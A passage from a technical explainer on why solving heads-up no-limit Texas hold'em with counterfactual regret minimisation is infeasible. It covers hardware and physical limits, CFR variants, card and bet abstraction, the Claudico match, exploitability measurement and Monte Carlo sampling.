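HUNL has about 2 × 10^147 times as many information sets as limit hold'em. If the time grows in proportion, one iteration on the same cluster would take 7 × 10^150 seconds, or 2 × 10^143 years, which is about 10^133 times the age of the universe.

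### One iteration on a modern GPU

Solvers have become much faster since then. In September 2026, Li and Huang presented a program that runs CFR on a graphics processor (GPU). It relies on the fact that the structure of an iteration never changes for a given game, only the numbers do. The program goes through the tree once, lists all its branches in flat arrays, and from then on updates a whole level of the tree at a time. On one Nvidia A100, an iteration took 0.397 milliseconds for a small piece of HUNL that starts on the turn and has 83,040 information sets. At the same rate, one iteration over the full game would take

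$$\frac{2.76\times10^{160}}{83{,}040}\times0.000397\ \text{s}\approx1.3\times10^{152}\ \text{s}.$$

This is about 18 times longer than the estimate for the 2015 cluster, which had 4,800 cores.

The calculation underestimates the time because the two papers count information sets differently. Johanson counts one for the player to act, and only where there is a decision to make, while Li and Huang count one for each player and include the endings of the game. HUNL has two endings for every decision point, so Li and Huang's method would give a total six times as large, which raises the estimate to 8 × 10^152 seconds.

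The test piece also has only 12 possible hands per player, so each of its information sets contains at most 12 game states, compared with 990 on the river in the real game. Li and Huang provide a better comparison with an endgame from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at HUNL. This endgame includes all the hands and has 36 million game states. An iteration took about 14 milliseconds, or 2.6 billion states per second. HUNL has 1.89 × 10^165 states including endings. Merging suits could reduce that by a factor of 24 at most, and one iteration at the same speed would then take about 3 × 10^154 seconds. Processing all of a player's hands together could reduce this time by up to a factor of a thousand.

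A small test can underestimate a GPU's speed on larger trees, because small trees leave most of the GPU idle. When Li and Huang increased the number of nodes in the turn example by a factor of 38, the time only tripled. At the largest size they tried, however, memory traffic had already reached 17% of the hardware's peak, so fuller use of the same memory could speed up the computation by at most a factor of about six.

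### More processors

CFR is well suited to parallel computing. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrites it as multiplications between vectors and sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros. Each matrix represents one level of a player's decision tree. Multiplying from the top down gives the probability of reaching each point, and multiplying from the bottom up gives the values.

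The tests covered seven games with up to tens of millions of nodes. On the largest game, the GPU version of CFR was about 4,100 times faster than the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a widely used library for research on games. On Kuhn poker, which has 58 nodes, it was 360 times slower, because starting each operation on the GPU took longer than the arithmetic.

Kim and Sandholm also worked out how far parallelism could go. If *P* is the number of nodes in a player's decision tree, *k* its height and *B* the largest number of branches at any node, then one iteration requires

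$$\text{total work}=\Theta(P),\qquad\text{steps in sequence}=\Theta(k\log B).$$

The second quantity is small for HUNL. A hand has room for at most 199 minimum raises, and no decision has more than 19,803 options. Ignoring constant factors, an iteration would therefore take only a few thousand sequential steps, and with unlimited processors it could finish almost instantly.

The total work stays the same, however. Even at the optimistic estimate of 1.3 × 10^152 seconds per iteration on a single A100, finishing one iteration in a year would take 4 × 10^144 A100s. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Kim and Sandholm note that their method makes solving faster but does not necessarily increase the size of the games that can be solved. Its memory use is still proportional to the size of the decision tree.

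### Physical limits

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. This limit depends on the energy in the universe and on how fast quantum mechanics allows a physical system to change, so better engineering can't raise it.

CFR's tables for HUNL would take up about 10^163 bits, 10^73 times Lloyd's figure. A single iteration must update 2.76 × 10^160 information sets. Even if each update were one elementary operation, an iteration would take 10^40 times as many operations as the universe could have performed in its history.

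The 2009 game, with its coarser chips, would need only about 2 × 10^49 bits for its tables, well within Lloyd's limit. The physical limits in this estimate don't rule out a full run of CFR on that game, but one iteration would still take about 10^31 years at the GPU's rate.

Rhode Island hold'em, an artificial poker game solved in 2005, has 3.94 million information sets after merging suits. Limit hold'em, solved ten years later, has 13.8 trillion. Better algorithms and hardware together produced this increase of nearly 22 doublings in a decade. Getting from limit hold'em to HUNL would take about 490 more doublings, or more than two centuries at the same pace. After about 250 of them, the tables would already fill all of Lloyd's 10^90 bits.

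### How many iterations?

Zinkevich and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average regret of a player who uses CFR for *T* iterations:

$$\bar R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of information sets where they act, and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regret is at most ε, so is the exploitability of their average strategies. Solving for *T* gives a number of iterations that is always enough:

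$$T=\left(\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

The number of iterations grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many iterations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

In limit hold'em, a player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds, has about 6.9 × 10^12 information sets after merging suits, and never has more than three options. For an exploitability of 1 mbb/g, the formula for CFR's proven bound gives 3 × 10^35 iterations. Bowling and colleagues needed 1,579 with CFR+, although its proven bound is no better than that of plain CFR. For HUNL, the formula gives about 6 × 10^335 iterations, which is an equally poor guide to how many a run would need.

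The bound is loose partly because it treats every information set as if the cards and the opponent always led there. At Ben's first decision, after Anna raises to 300, he could hold any of 1,326 hands, and the bound counts the largest possible regret in full for each. But Ben holds only one hand at a time, so the correct weights for all 1,326 add up to at most 1. Zinkevich and colleagues mention that they can tighten the bound for poker so that it no longer depends on how finely the game distinguishes the cards. If we count only a player's 3,189 betting situations in limit hold'em instead of the information sets, the requirement falls to about 7 × 10^16 iterations.

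That is still far more than 1,579, because the bound also assumes that the whole range of payoffs is at stake in every decision, although most pots are small. It also has to hold against an opponent who chooses the most damaging strategy in every iteration, whereas in self-play the opponent is only trying to improve their own strategy.

### Faster variants of CFR

CFR+ replaces negative total regrets with zero after every iteration. In the worked example with Ben's queens, folding had a total regret of −2.5 after two iterations. Under plain CFR, folding would have to make up all of that before Ben tried it again, whereas under CFR+ he would start folding some of the time as soon as it did better than his current strategy. CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy, with iteration *t* counting *t* times.

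In practice, CFR+ updates the players alternately, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. This speeds up convergence, but the usual proof no longer holds, because with alternating updates both players can have zero regret and still be highly exploitable. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repairs the proof and recovers the original error bound by showing that each update in CFR and CFR+ improves the player's strategy.

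CFR+ can still take a long time to recover from an early mistake. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first strategy plays each a third of the time and loses about 333,333 on average. Measured against that loss, the actions that pay 0 and 1 have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so the next strategy plays each about half the time. Their regrets then change by only about half a point per iteration, and CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always chooses the best action.

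Brown and Sandholm solve this by giving early iterations less weight in the regrets as well. If iteration *t* counts *t* times, the same problem takes 970 iterations. The version they recommend, discounted CFR, multiplies positive regrets by $t^{3/2}/(t^{3/2}+1)$ after iteration *t* and halves negative ones. It usually reduced exploitability two to three times further than CFR+ on parts of HUNL, and the two did about equally well on a small version of the card game Goofspiel. They report that researchers usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations.

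Predictive CFR+ tries to anticipate the next update. It calculates each strategy as if the regrets from the latest iteration were about to occur again. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, describe its update rule as the best on most benchmarks, though it does less well on some poker games. Li and Huang compared all four methods on two small pieces of HUNL, using 1,000 iterations with alternating updates. These are the exploitabilities they measured:

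| Method | River | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.00535 | 0.0525 |
| CFR+ | 0.000584 | 0.000933 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0000854 | 0.000270 |
| Predictive CFR+ | 0.000551 | 0.000994 |

On the turn, discounted CFR reached an exploitability 194 times lower than plain CFR's. If plain CFR's error fell in proportion to 1/√*T*, it would need about 38 million iterations to catch up. The ranking depends on the details, however, and predictive CFR+ did best on both pieces when both players updated at the same time.

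The theory has lagged behind these results. Other methods have guaranteed an error proportional to 1/*T* since the early 2000s, but they are slower in practice on large games. With predictive regret matching+, the rule behind predictive CFR+, the error can fall as slowly as 1/√*T* even in a game with three actions per player. Zhang and colleagues traced this to shrinking regrets. The smaller the regrets, the more each new result changes the strategy, and eventually the opponent can no longer predict it. The researchers' variant prevents the regrets from shrinking, and they proved that its error falls as 1/*T* in zero-sum games where each player moves once.

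The extension of the result to CFR covers only games with an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability. HUNL has no such equilibrium, because it would require players to sometimes fold an unbeatable hand on the river when they could gain by calling.

Solving the full game of HUNL would still be infeasible even if a perfect method needed one iteration instead of 1,000, because that would remove only three of the 150 or so powers of ten in the running time.

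### In what sense is the game intractable?

Computer scientists often call a problem intractable if the time to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. By this definition, two-player zero-sum games with hidden information are tractable when the input is the game tree. Bowling and colleagues credit Koller and Megiddo with the first polynomial-time method, in 1992, which used linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints). CFR needs memory that grows linearly with the number of information sets, while efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of that number.

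The game tree of HUNL is vastly larger than the game's rules, which fit on a page. Raising the stacks from 20,000 to 80,000 chips changes one number in the rules but roughly squares the number of betting sequences. An algorithm can therefore be efficient for the size of the tree and still be hopelessly slow for a game with short rules.

The table that CFR would need for HUNL would not fit in the observable universe. Limit hold'em needed a table of a few hundred terabytes, which compression and a cluster of ordinary computers could handle. Predictions about what computers will never do have a poor record, including in poker: limit hold'em was solved 18 years after Koller and Pfeffer wrote in 1997 about solving "full-scale poker" that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so".

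## Can the game be made smaller before it is solved?

For many years, poker programs applied CFR to a smaller game instead of the full one. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) divides this method into three steps. Researchers first build a small game, called an *abstraction*, that is strategically similar to the original. They then solve the abstraction and convert its solution into a strategy for the original game. Some reductions lose nothing, but they leave HUNL far too large, so the abstractions used in practice also merge situations that call for different play.

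### Merging suits

A solver loses nothing by merging hands that differ only in the names of their suits. The saving falls short of the maximum factor of 24 because some relabellings leave a hand unchanged. Before the flop, a pair of aces comes in only 6 versions, an ace and king of the same suit in 4, and an ace and king of different suits in 12. As more cards arrive, more suits appear, and nearly every relabelling changes something. The merged counts for each round are in Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*:

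| Round | Cards a player can see | After merging suits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 1,326 | 169 | 7.8 times |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 20.2 times |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 22.1 times |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 23.1 times |

Lossless merging of this kind was enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em, which has 3.1 billion nodes. HUNL has roughly 10^161 information sets, and merging reduces that number by little more than one order of magnitude.

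### Why CFR cannot merge betting histories

When two sequences of moves in chess lead to the same position (a *transposition*), a program can analyse the position once and use the result for both. This works because both players can see the whole position. In poker, the earlier betting affects which hands a player is likely to hold, so CFR has to keep different betting histories separate even when they lead to the same pot and stacks.

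Suppose Ben has two queens again, and Anna has either two aces or two jacks. There are six ways to hold each pair, so the two are equally likely at first. The hand can reach the flop with 600 chips in the pot in two ways:

- Anna raises to 300 and Ben calls.
- Anna calls, Ben raises to 300 and Anna calls.

The stacks are the same in both cases, and Ben acts first on the flop. Suppose Anna raises at once with 90% of her aces and 30% of her jacks, and otherwise takes the second route. The five public cards are low and help neither player. Nobody bets until the river, where Anna bets 600 with either hand. Ben must pay 600 for a chance to win 1,200.

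| | Anna raised first | Anna called first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of aces | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Weight of jacks | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 |
| Chance that Ben's queens win | 25% | 87.5% |
| Value of calling, in chips | −150 | +975 |
| Ben's best action | Fold | Call |

If Ben had to treat the two histories as one, he would call in both, because Anna's combined range is half aces and half jacks and a call against it gains 300 chips on average. Folding after the first history and calling after the second gains 390 on average. Merging the histories costs him an average of 90 chips, nearly one big blind, each time he faces this bet. Anna could increase this loss by always raising first with her aces, since Ben would still call.

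Two histories could safely share a strategy if both players' ranges were the same after each. But the ranges depend on the players' strategies, which CFR changes in every iteration, so it is impossible to tell in advance which histories to merge.

### Grouping similar hands

Any further reduction must lose something. One approach is to sort hands into groups, called *buckets*, and play every hand in a bucket the same way. A simple measure for sorting them is *hand strength*, the probability that a hand beats a random opposing hand on the river. In earlier rounds, programs average this probability over all the public cards that could still come.

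Two hands can have almost the same average strength but develop very differently. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pair of sixes and a king and queen of the same suit. Before the flop, their expected strengths are 0.633 and 0.634, so a program that groups hands by expected strength would put them together. But the sixes usually end up as a middling hand, while the king and queen often become either very strong or very weak.

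Squaring the strengths before averaging them gives more credit to hands that may improve. A hand that always ends at 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that ends at 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability scores 0.41. A more thorough method compares the full distributions of final strengths. The *earth mover's distance* treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. The sixes are at a distance of 3.1 from a pair of fours and 5.3 from the king and queen.

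Given a distance between hands, a standard clustering algorithm, *k-means*, can form the buckets. It assigns each hand to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its hands, and repeats. Johanson and colleagues describe sorting the 2.4 billion river combinations into from a thousand to a million or more buckets.

Many programs also use *imperfect recall*, which means that they discard the buckets their hand was in on earlier rounds. Suppose a program can handle 10,000 card situations on the river. If it keeps the bucket from each of the four rounds, it can have only ten buckets per round, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If it discards the first three, it can use all 10,000 to describe its current hand.

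CFR's convergence proof assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) extended the guarantee to some games with imperfect recall, but not to the abstractions typical in poker. An imperfect-recall abstraction may not have an equilibrium of the kind CFR is designed to find, with separate action probabilities at each information set. Nevertheless, Johanson and colleagues found in limit hold'em that strategies from imperfect-recall abstractions were less exploitable than strategies from perfect-recall abstractions, and also won more in direct matches.

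### Cutting the bet sizes

Grouping cards alone cannot make HUNL small enough. Even if a program put every hand in one bucket, it would still face 1.13 × 10^151 betting sequences, each with its own decision, so it also has to limit the bets it considers.

A common solution is to allow only a few bet sizes, expressed as fractions of the pot. The smallest useful set of actions is fold, call, bet the pot, and go all-in. A pot-sized bet or raise triples the pot when the opponent calls. If both players start by putting in 100 chips, the pot can grow from 200 to 600, 1,800, 5,400 and 16,200. Another pot-sized bet would exceed the stacks, so a hand can include at most four before someone goes all-in, compared with 199 minimum raises in the full game.

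This menu is small enough to count by hand. After *k* pot-sized bets and calls in the earlier rounds, a new round contains 4(5 − *k*) decision points, ignoring the cards. There is one way to finish the round without a bet, and there are two ways to finish it at each higher level of the pot, because either player can make the first bet. Adding up the four rounds gives

$$20+100+340+900=1{,}360$$

decision points, compared with 6,378 in limit hold'em. Even with every hand kept separate except for equivalent suits, the game has only about 2.2 × 10^12 information sets, a sixth as many as limit hold'em. A powerful cluster could solve it with CFR.

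Each extra bet size enlarges the tree, so a program that allows more bet sizes has to use coarser card buckets. Designers usually compromise between the two. Claudico, which Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, allowed bets from a tenth of the pot to all-in and also grouped its cards. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried describes the reduction as approximating a game of 10^165 states by one of 10^14.

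### Translating an opponent's bet

A program can keep its own bets to the menu, but its opponent can bet any legal amount. The program then needs a rule to convert a bet that isn't in its abstraction into one that is. Let *x* be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let *A* and *B* be the nearest smaller and larger sizes on the menu. Claudico treated the bet as *A* with probability

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

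and as *B* otherwise. Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced this rule, the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*, in 2013.

Suppose Anna bets 400 into a pot of 600, and the program's menu has only half the pot and the full pot. Then *x* = ⅔, *A* = ½ and *B* = 1, so

$$f=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac32}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac53}=0.6.$$

The program responds as if Anna had bet 300 chips with probability 0.6, and as if she had bet 600 with probability 0.4.

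The formula comes from simple poker games in which the bettor has either a winning hand or a bluff. To make bluffing unprofitable, the other player must call a bet of *x* pots with probability 1/(1 + *x*). This probability is ⅔ for a half-pot bet, ½ for a pot-sized bet and 0.6 for Anna's actual bet. The translated strategy also calls Anna's bet with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.6. The two probabilities are equal for every *x* between *A* and *B*.

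Choosing randomly between the two nearest bet sizes, with probabilities based linearly on distance, would work badly when the sizes are far apart. With 600 chips in the pot and 19,700 behind, an all-in bet is about 33 times the pot. A bet of 17 times the pot lies halfway between a pot-sized bet and all-in, so the linear rule would treat it as a pot-sized bet half the time. The pseudo-harmonic mapping does so only 5.6% of the time.

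But even a good mapping leaves the program using a strategy for the wrong pot size. If it calls Anna's bet of 400, the real pot is 1,400 chips, but the program continues with a strategy for a pot of either 1,200 or 1,800. Later bets can compound the error.

### When a finer abstraction is worse

A larger abstraction doesn't always give a better strategy. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes cases in which refining an abstraction made the resulting strategy more exploitable in the original game.

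A small invented game illustrates the problem. Player 1 can play safe or gamble, and player 2 can respond in an ordinary way or with a clever counter. These are player 1's payoffs:

| | Ordinary response | Clever counter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 1 | −10 |

Suppose player 1 can either play safe, which guarantees 0, or gamble, which loses 10 if player 2 makes the right counter. The best strategy in the full game is to play safe. If an abstraction leaves out both the gamble and the counter, player 1 can only play safe, so the abstraction's solution is also optimal in the full game. If we refine the abstraction by adding the gamble but not the counter, the solution is to gamble every time, which loses 10 against an opponent who uses the counter. The finer abstraction gives a worse strategy because it lets player 1 exploit weaknesses that a real opponent doesn't have.

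Waugh and colleagues also proved that, in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, refining one player's abstraction cannot make that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable as long as the opponent plays the unabstracted game. In the example, player 1 would see the clever counter and play safe. The CFR-BR algorithm applies this idea by training an abstract strategy against a best response from the real game. With perfect recall, it converges to the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent. Johanson and colleagues report that, in practice, the exploitability of these strategies can be as little as a third of that of ordinary CFR strategies in the same abstraction. But CFR-BR has to go through the real game tree repeatedly, so in HUNL it runs into the problem that abstraction was meant to solve.

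### Claudico against the professionals

Claudico played the first match between a computer and top professionals at no-limit hold'em, in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Its strategy came from several months of CFR on 961 processor cores. On the river, it also solved the rest of the hand during play.

Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk each played 20,000 hands against Claudico. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the players and gave each pair the same cards with the sides reversed. Together, the professionals won 732,713 chips, or 91.6 mbb/g. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. The margin was also smaller than in some matches between professionals, such as Polk's earlier win over Ben Sulsky by about 247 mbb/g over 15,000 hands.

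Ganzfried traces two of Claudico's worst mistakes to translation. In one hand, Claudico had an ace and a four of the same suit, put in nearly 10,000 chips before the flop and then folded. Calling needed only about a 25% chance of winning to be profitable, and Claudico had about 33% against its opponent's pair of nines. But because of an earlier translation, it was using a strategy for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000 chips.

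In the other hand, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and this time it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing three quarters of its stack. Polk agreed that both plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy was designed for. He considered translation the program's biggest weakness.

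When the real pot differs from the pot in the simplified game, some programs make a bet they would not otherwise make to correct the difference, but that bet can be a bad play. A program can avoid this by solving the rest of the hand with the true pot size, although Claudico did so only on the river.

The river solver had a different weakness, because it grouped hands by their chance of winning. Suppose three spades are on the table and a player has a worthless three and two. If the three is a spade, the opponent is less likely to have a strong flush, which makes the hand better for a large bluff. The hand almost never wins at showdown with or without the spade, so Claudico put both versions in the same bucket. The team removed Claudico's largest river bets partway through the match for this reason, though Kim later said those bets had been profitable.

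### Measuring how exploitable the programs are

A match measures how a program does against particular opponents, who may not find its worst weaknesses. Finding the best possible opponent in HUNL would require a search of the full game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead introduces *local best response*, a method that uses a simple opponent with full access to the program's strategy.

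The opponent tracks the program's exact range. It starts with every possible hand equally likely and reweights the hands after each of the program's actions, as with Anna's aces and jacks above.

To choose an action, the opponent looks only one step ahead and assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. If *P* is the pot, *c* the amount needed to call and *w* the probability of winning at showdown, then calling is worth

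$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c.$$

For a bet or raise of *a* more chips, let *q* be the probability that the program folds, and *w′* the probability of winning against the hands it continues with. The value is

$$U(a)=qP+(1-q)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Folding is worth 0, and the opponent picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the opponent can check or bet 600 into a pot of 600, and wins 40% of the time at showdown after a check. Checking is worth 240 chips. If the program folds 60% of its range to the bet, and the opponent wins 25% of the time when called, betting is worth 360 + 0.4 × (300 − 450) = 300 chips, so the opponent bets.

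This opponent follows the rules of poker, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of the best possible opponent, and they are a lower bound on how much the program can lose. The bound can be loose because the opponent bets too readily. Against a player who always calls, the best possible opponent would win about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, and 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call until the turn.

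They tested four programs from the annual competition, all of which used abstractions of both cards and bets. They also tested a program that kept every hand separate but used only the menu of fold, call, pot and all-in, with stacks of 100 big blinds. These are the opponent's average winnings in mbb/g:

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized bets and all-in, from the turn | 55 bet sizes and all-in, from the turn |
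|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| All hands separate | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g in the last test, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 mbb/g in each match.

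Most of the losses came from the card buckets. The two Hyperborean programs lost over 4,700 mbb/g even when the opponent used only bet sizes from the programs' own menus, which required no translation. Letting the opponent use other bet sizes increased the loss by about 300 mbb/g for the 2013 version and had no significant effect on the 2014 version.

Keeping all the hands separate removed this weakness but left the program with very few bet sizes. An opponent restricted to the same bet sizes could win at most 90 mbb/g from it, and local best response lost to it under that restriction. With other bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 mbb/g. Randomising how the program translated those bets into its own sizes reduced this only to about 1,981 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling concluded that programs would need a substantially different approach to get close to an equilibrium in HUNL.

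### The case for better abstractions

These losses are worst cases, because local best response can look up what the program would do with every possible hand, which a human opponent cannot. Claudico lost far less to the professionals. Exploitability also doesn't predict who wins a match. For example, Slumbot beat Act1 despite losing more to local best response.

Sandholm acknowledges that pathologies have cast doubt on the whole approach, but argues that they matter less in large games. Programs with finer abstractions have generally played better against other programs, and experiments in limit hold'em also found them less exploitable. There are also theoretical guarantees, such as the limits on the loss from abstraction that Kroer and Sandholm proved in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014). But according to Ganzfried, the first algorithms with such bounds could handle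 only a tiny poker game with a five-card deck.

More recently, Fu, Yin and colleagues found that the usual methods of grouping hands into buckets lose a lot of information because they ignore how a hand developed. Grouping river hands only by how often they win, tie and lose against the opponent's possible hands gives just 20,687 different results, so any buckets beyond that number are useless. Including the same kind of information from earlier rounds increases the number of distinguishable classes to 638,585,633. In a test game with 40 cards and three betting rounds, strategies that used this history were almost as good as strategies computed with only equivalent suits merged, and much less exploitable than strategies that ignored the history.

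The gain is harder to keep when there are few buckets. *KrwEmd* (2025) groups hands by comparing their chances of winning in the current and earlier rounds. In *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that KrwEmd performed about as well as older clustering methods on the same test game.

Fu, Liu and colleagues replaced buckets with mixtures. Their program stores a limited number of strategies and gives each hand its own weighted average of them. If one stored strategy raises 90% of the time and another 20%, the program raises 69% of the time with a hand whose weights are 0.7 and 0.3. It can therefore play similar hands similarly without having to play them identically. The resulting strategies were clearly less exploitable than those from three clustering methods that used the same amount of storage. The researchers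 have not proved that the method converges.

In *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2026) first run a few iterations of CFR without abstraction, then group hands by their estimated values at every later decision. This can separate hands that are equally strong but differ in how useful they are as bluffs. On HUNL river endgames with 50 buckets, the method reduced exploitability by 16% to 27% compared with grouping hands by their chance of winning. With 200 buckets, ten initial iterations made the result 7% worse, while 500 made it 24% better. Reductions of over 80% occurred only in a variant with two sets of public cards. Because the method starts by running CFR on the unabstracted game, it can only simplify games small enough for that step.

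In *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), a large language model does the sorting without any game-tree traversal. The model, GPT-5.5, reads a description of the game, proposes features such as how easily a hand could be overtaken, and scores each hand on them. A clustering algorithm then forms the buckets. Li and Huang tested these on two turn endgames that the developers of Libratus had released. The baseline was grouping by expected hand strength:

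| Buckets | Change in exploitability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28% higher |
| 50 | 22% lower |
| 100 | 62% lower |

With 50 buckets, a conventional method that also considers how much a hand's strength may change was still better than the language model's buckets. Its exploitability was 0.5% and 2.5% of the pot in the two endgames, compared with 1.4% and 4.8% for the language model's.

None of these card-grouping experiments measured exploitability in the whole of HUNL, and none of the methods reduces the number of betting sequences. Other work chooses the bet sizes automatically. Sandholm describes a method that adjusts the sizes while solving the game, and reaches the best choice if the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any local optimum is also the best overall. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a HUNL program that learns to choose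 any fraction of the pot and rounds it to the nearest legal bet. The program uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the strategy directly from the results of play, so it does not need a separate CFR table entry for every bet.

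## Can sampling, pruning or neural networks spare CFR the full traversal?

Plain CFR visits the whole tree in every iteration and stores numbers for every infoset-action. Several methods relax one or both of these requirements. They affect the three costs of a run in different ways:

| Method | Memory | Time per iteration | Number of iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Unchanged | Much lower | Higher |
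| Regret-based pruning | Unchanged | Lower | Often lower |
| Best-response pruning | Lower, but only later in the run | Lower | Unchanged |
| Adding actions during the run | Lower at first | Lower at first | Somewhat higher |
| Neural networks | Much lower | Much lower, through sampling | An error remains however long the run |

### Sampling the tree

Monte Carlo CFR visits a random part of the tree in each iteration. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) showed that its regret updates are the same as CFR's on average. When the algorithm visits an information set, it divides the regret it finds there by *q*, the probability of visiting that set. When it doesn't visit, it adds nothing. For example, a regret of 2 at an information set visited in one iteration out of ten counts as 20 on that visit, which averages out to 2 per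 iteration.

In *external sampling*, each traversal updates one player's regrets. The algorithm deals one set of cards and tries every action at that player's decisions. At the opponent's decisions, it picks one action at random from the opponent's current strategy. The probability of reaching an information set then equals the weight CFR gives its regrets, so the two cancel and the algorithm can add up differences in payoff.

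This works well when there are only a few actions, but not in HUNL. Suppose the algorithm is updating Anna's regrets, and Ben's current strategy is to check and call every time. Anna can bet in all four rounds, and there are about 6 × 10^15 ways to choose four bet sizes that fit into her stack. At 2.6 billion states per second, the speed Li and Huang reached on a GPU, a single traversal for one deal of the cards would take 27 days.

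*Outcome sampling* follows one path from the deal to the end of the hand, so even in HUNL an iteration takes at most a few hundred steps. The updating player usually follows the current strategy, but with probability ε picks an action uniformly at random, so that every action can be sampled.

Sampling adds variance. If ε is 0.5 and Anna's current strategy never raises to 301, outcome sampling tries that raise at her first decision with probability 0.5/19,803, or once in 39,606 iterations. When it does, it multiplies the result by 39,606. A win of 3 big blinds then counts as nearly 119,000, while in all other iterations the estimated value of the raise is zero. The average is correct, but it becomes reliable only after a very large number of iterations. The problem gets worse with depth. El Jaafari (2025), in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, notes that for a path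 with *d* decisions and at most |*A*| actions at each, the guaranteed sampling probability is only (ε/|*A*|)^*d*.

A *baseline* can reduce the variance. The algorithm keeps a rough estimate *b*(*a*) of the value of each action and uses the sample only to correct it. If it samples action *a* with probability *q*(*a*) and observes the value *v*, its new estimate is

$$\hat v(a)=b(a)+\frac{v-b(a)}{q(a)},$$

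and for every action it didn't sample, the estimate is simply *b*(*a*). Consider Ben's queens again, with values of −1 for folding, 0.5 for calling and 2 for raising. Suppose the algorithm samples each action a third of the time, and its baselines are −1, 0.4 and 1.7. These are the estimates for fold, call and raise:

| Sampled action | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | −3, 0, 0 | −1, 0.4, 1.7 |
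| Call | 0, 1.5, 0 | −1, 0.7, 1.7 |
| Raise | 0, 0, 6 | −1, 0.4, 2.6 |
| Average | −1, 0.5, 2 | −1, 0.5, 2 |

Both columns have the correct average, but the estimates with a baseline vary much less. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) tested this on Leduc hold'em, a small research game with six cards and two betting rounds. A version with learned baselines and the CFR+ update took one million iterations to reach an exploitability that plain Monte Carlo CFR took about 250 million to reach. By then it was performing almost as well as a version that used the exact values as baselines, so better baselines could hardly have improved it further.

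Sampling's convergence guarantee is weaker than plain CFR's only by a constant factor for a given confidence level. With external sampling, a player's regret is at most $1+\sqrt{2/\rho}$ times plain CFR's bound with probability at least 1 − ρ (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, 2019). At 95% confidence, this factor is about 7.3, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes about 54 times as many iterations. In practice, Lanctot and colleagues found that sampling needed more iterations than plain CFR but often converged much faster overall, because each iteration took much less computation.

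### How much of HUNL could sampling cover?

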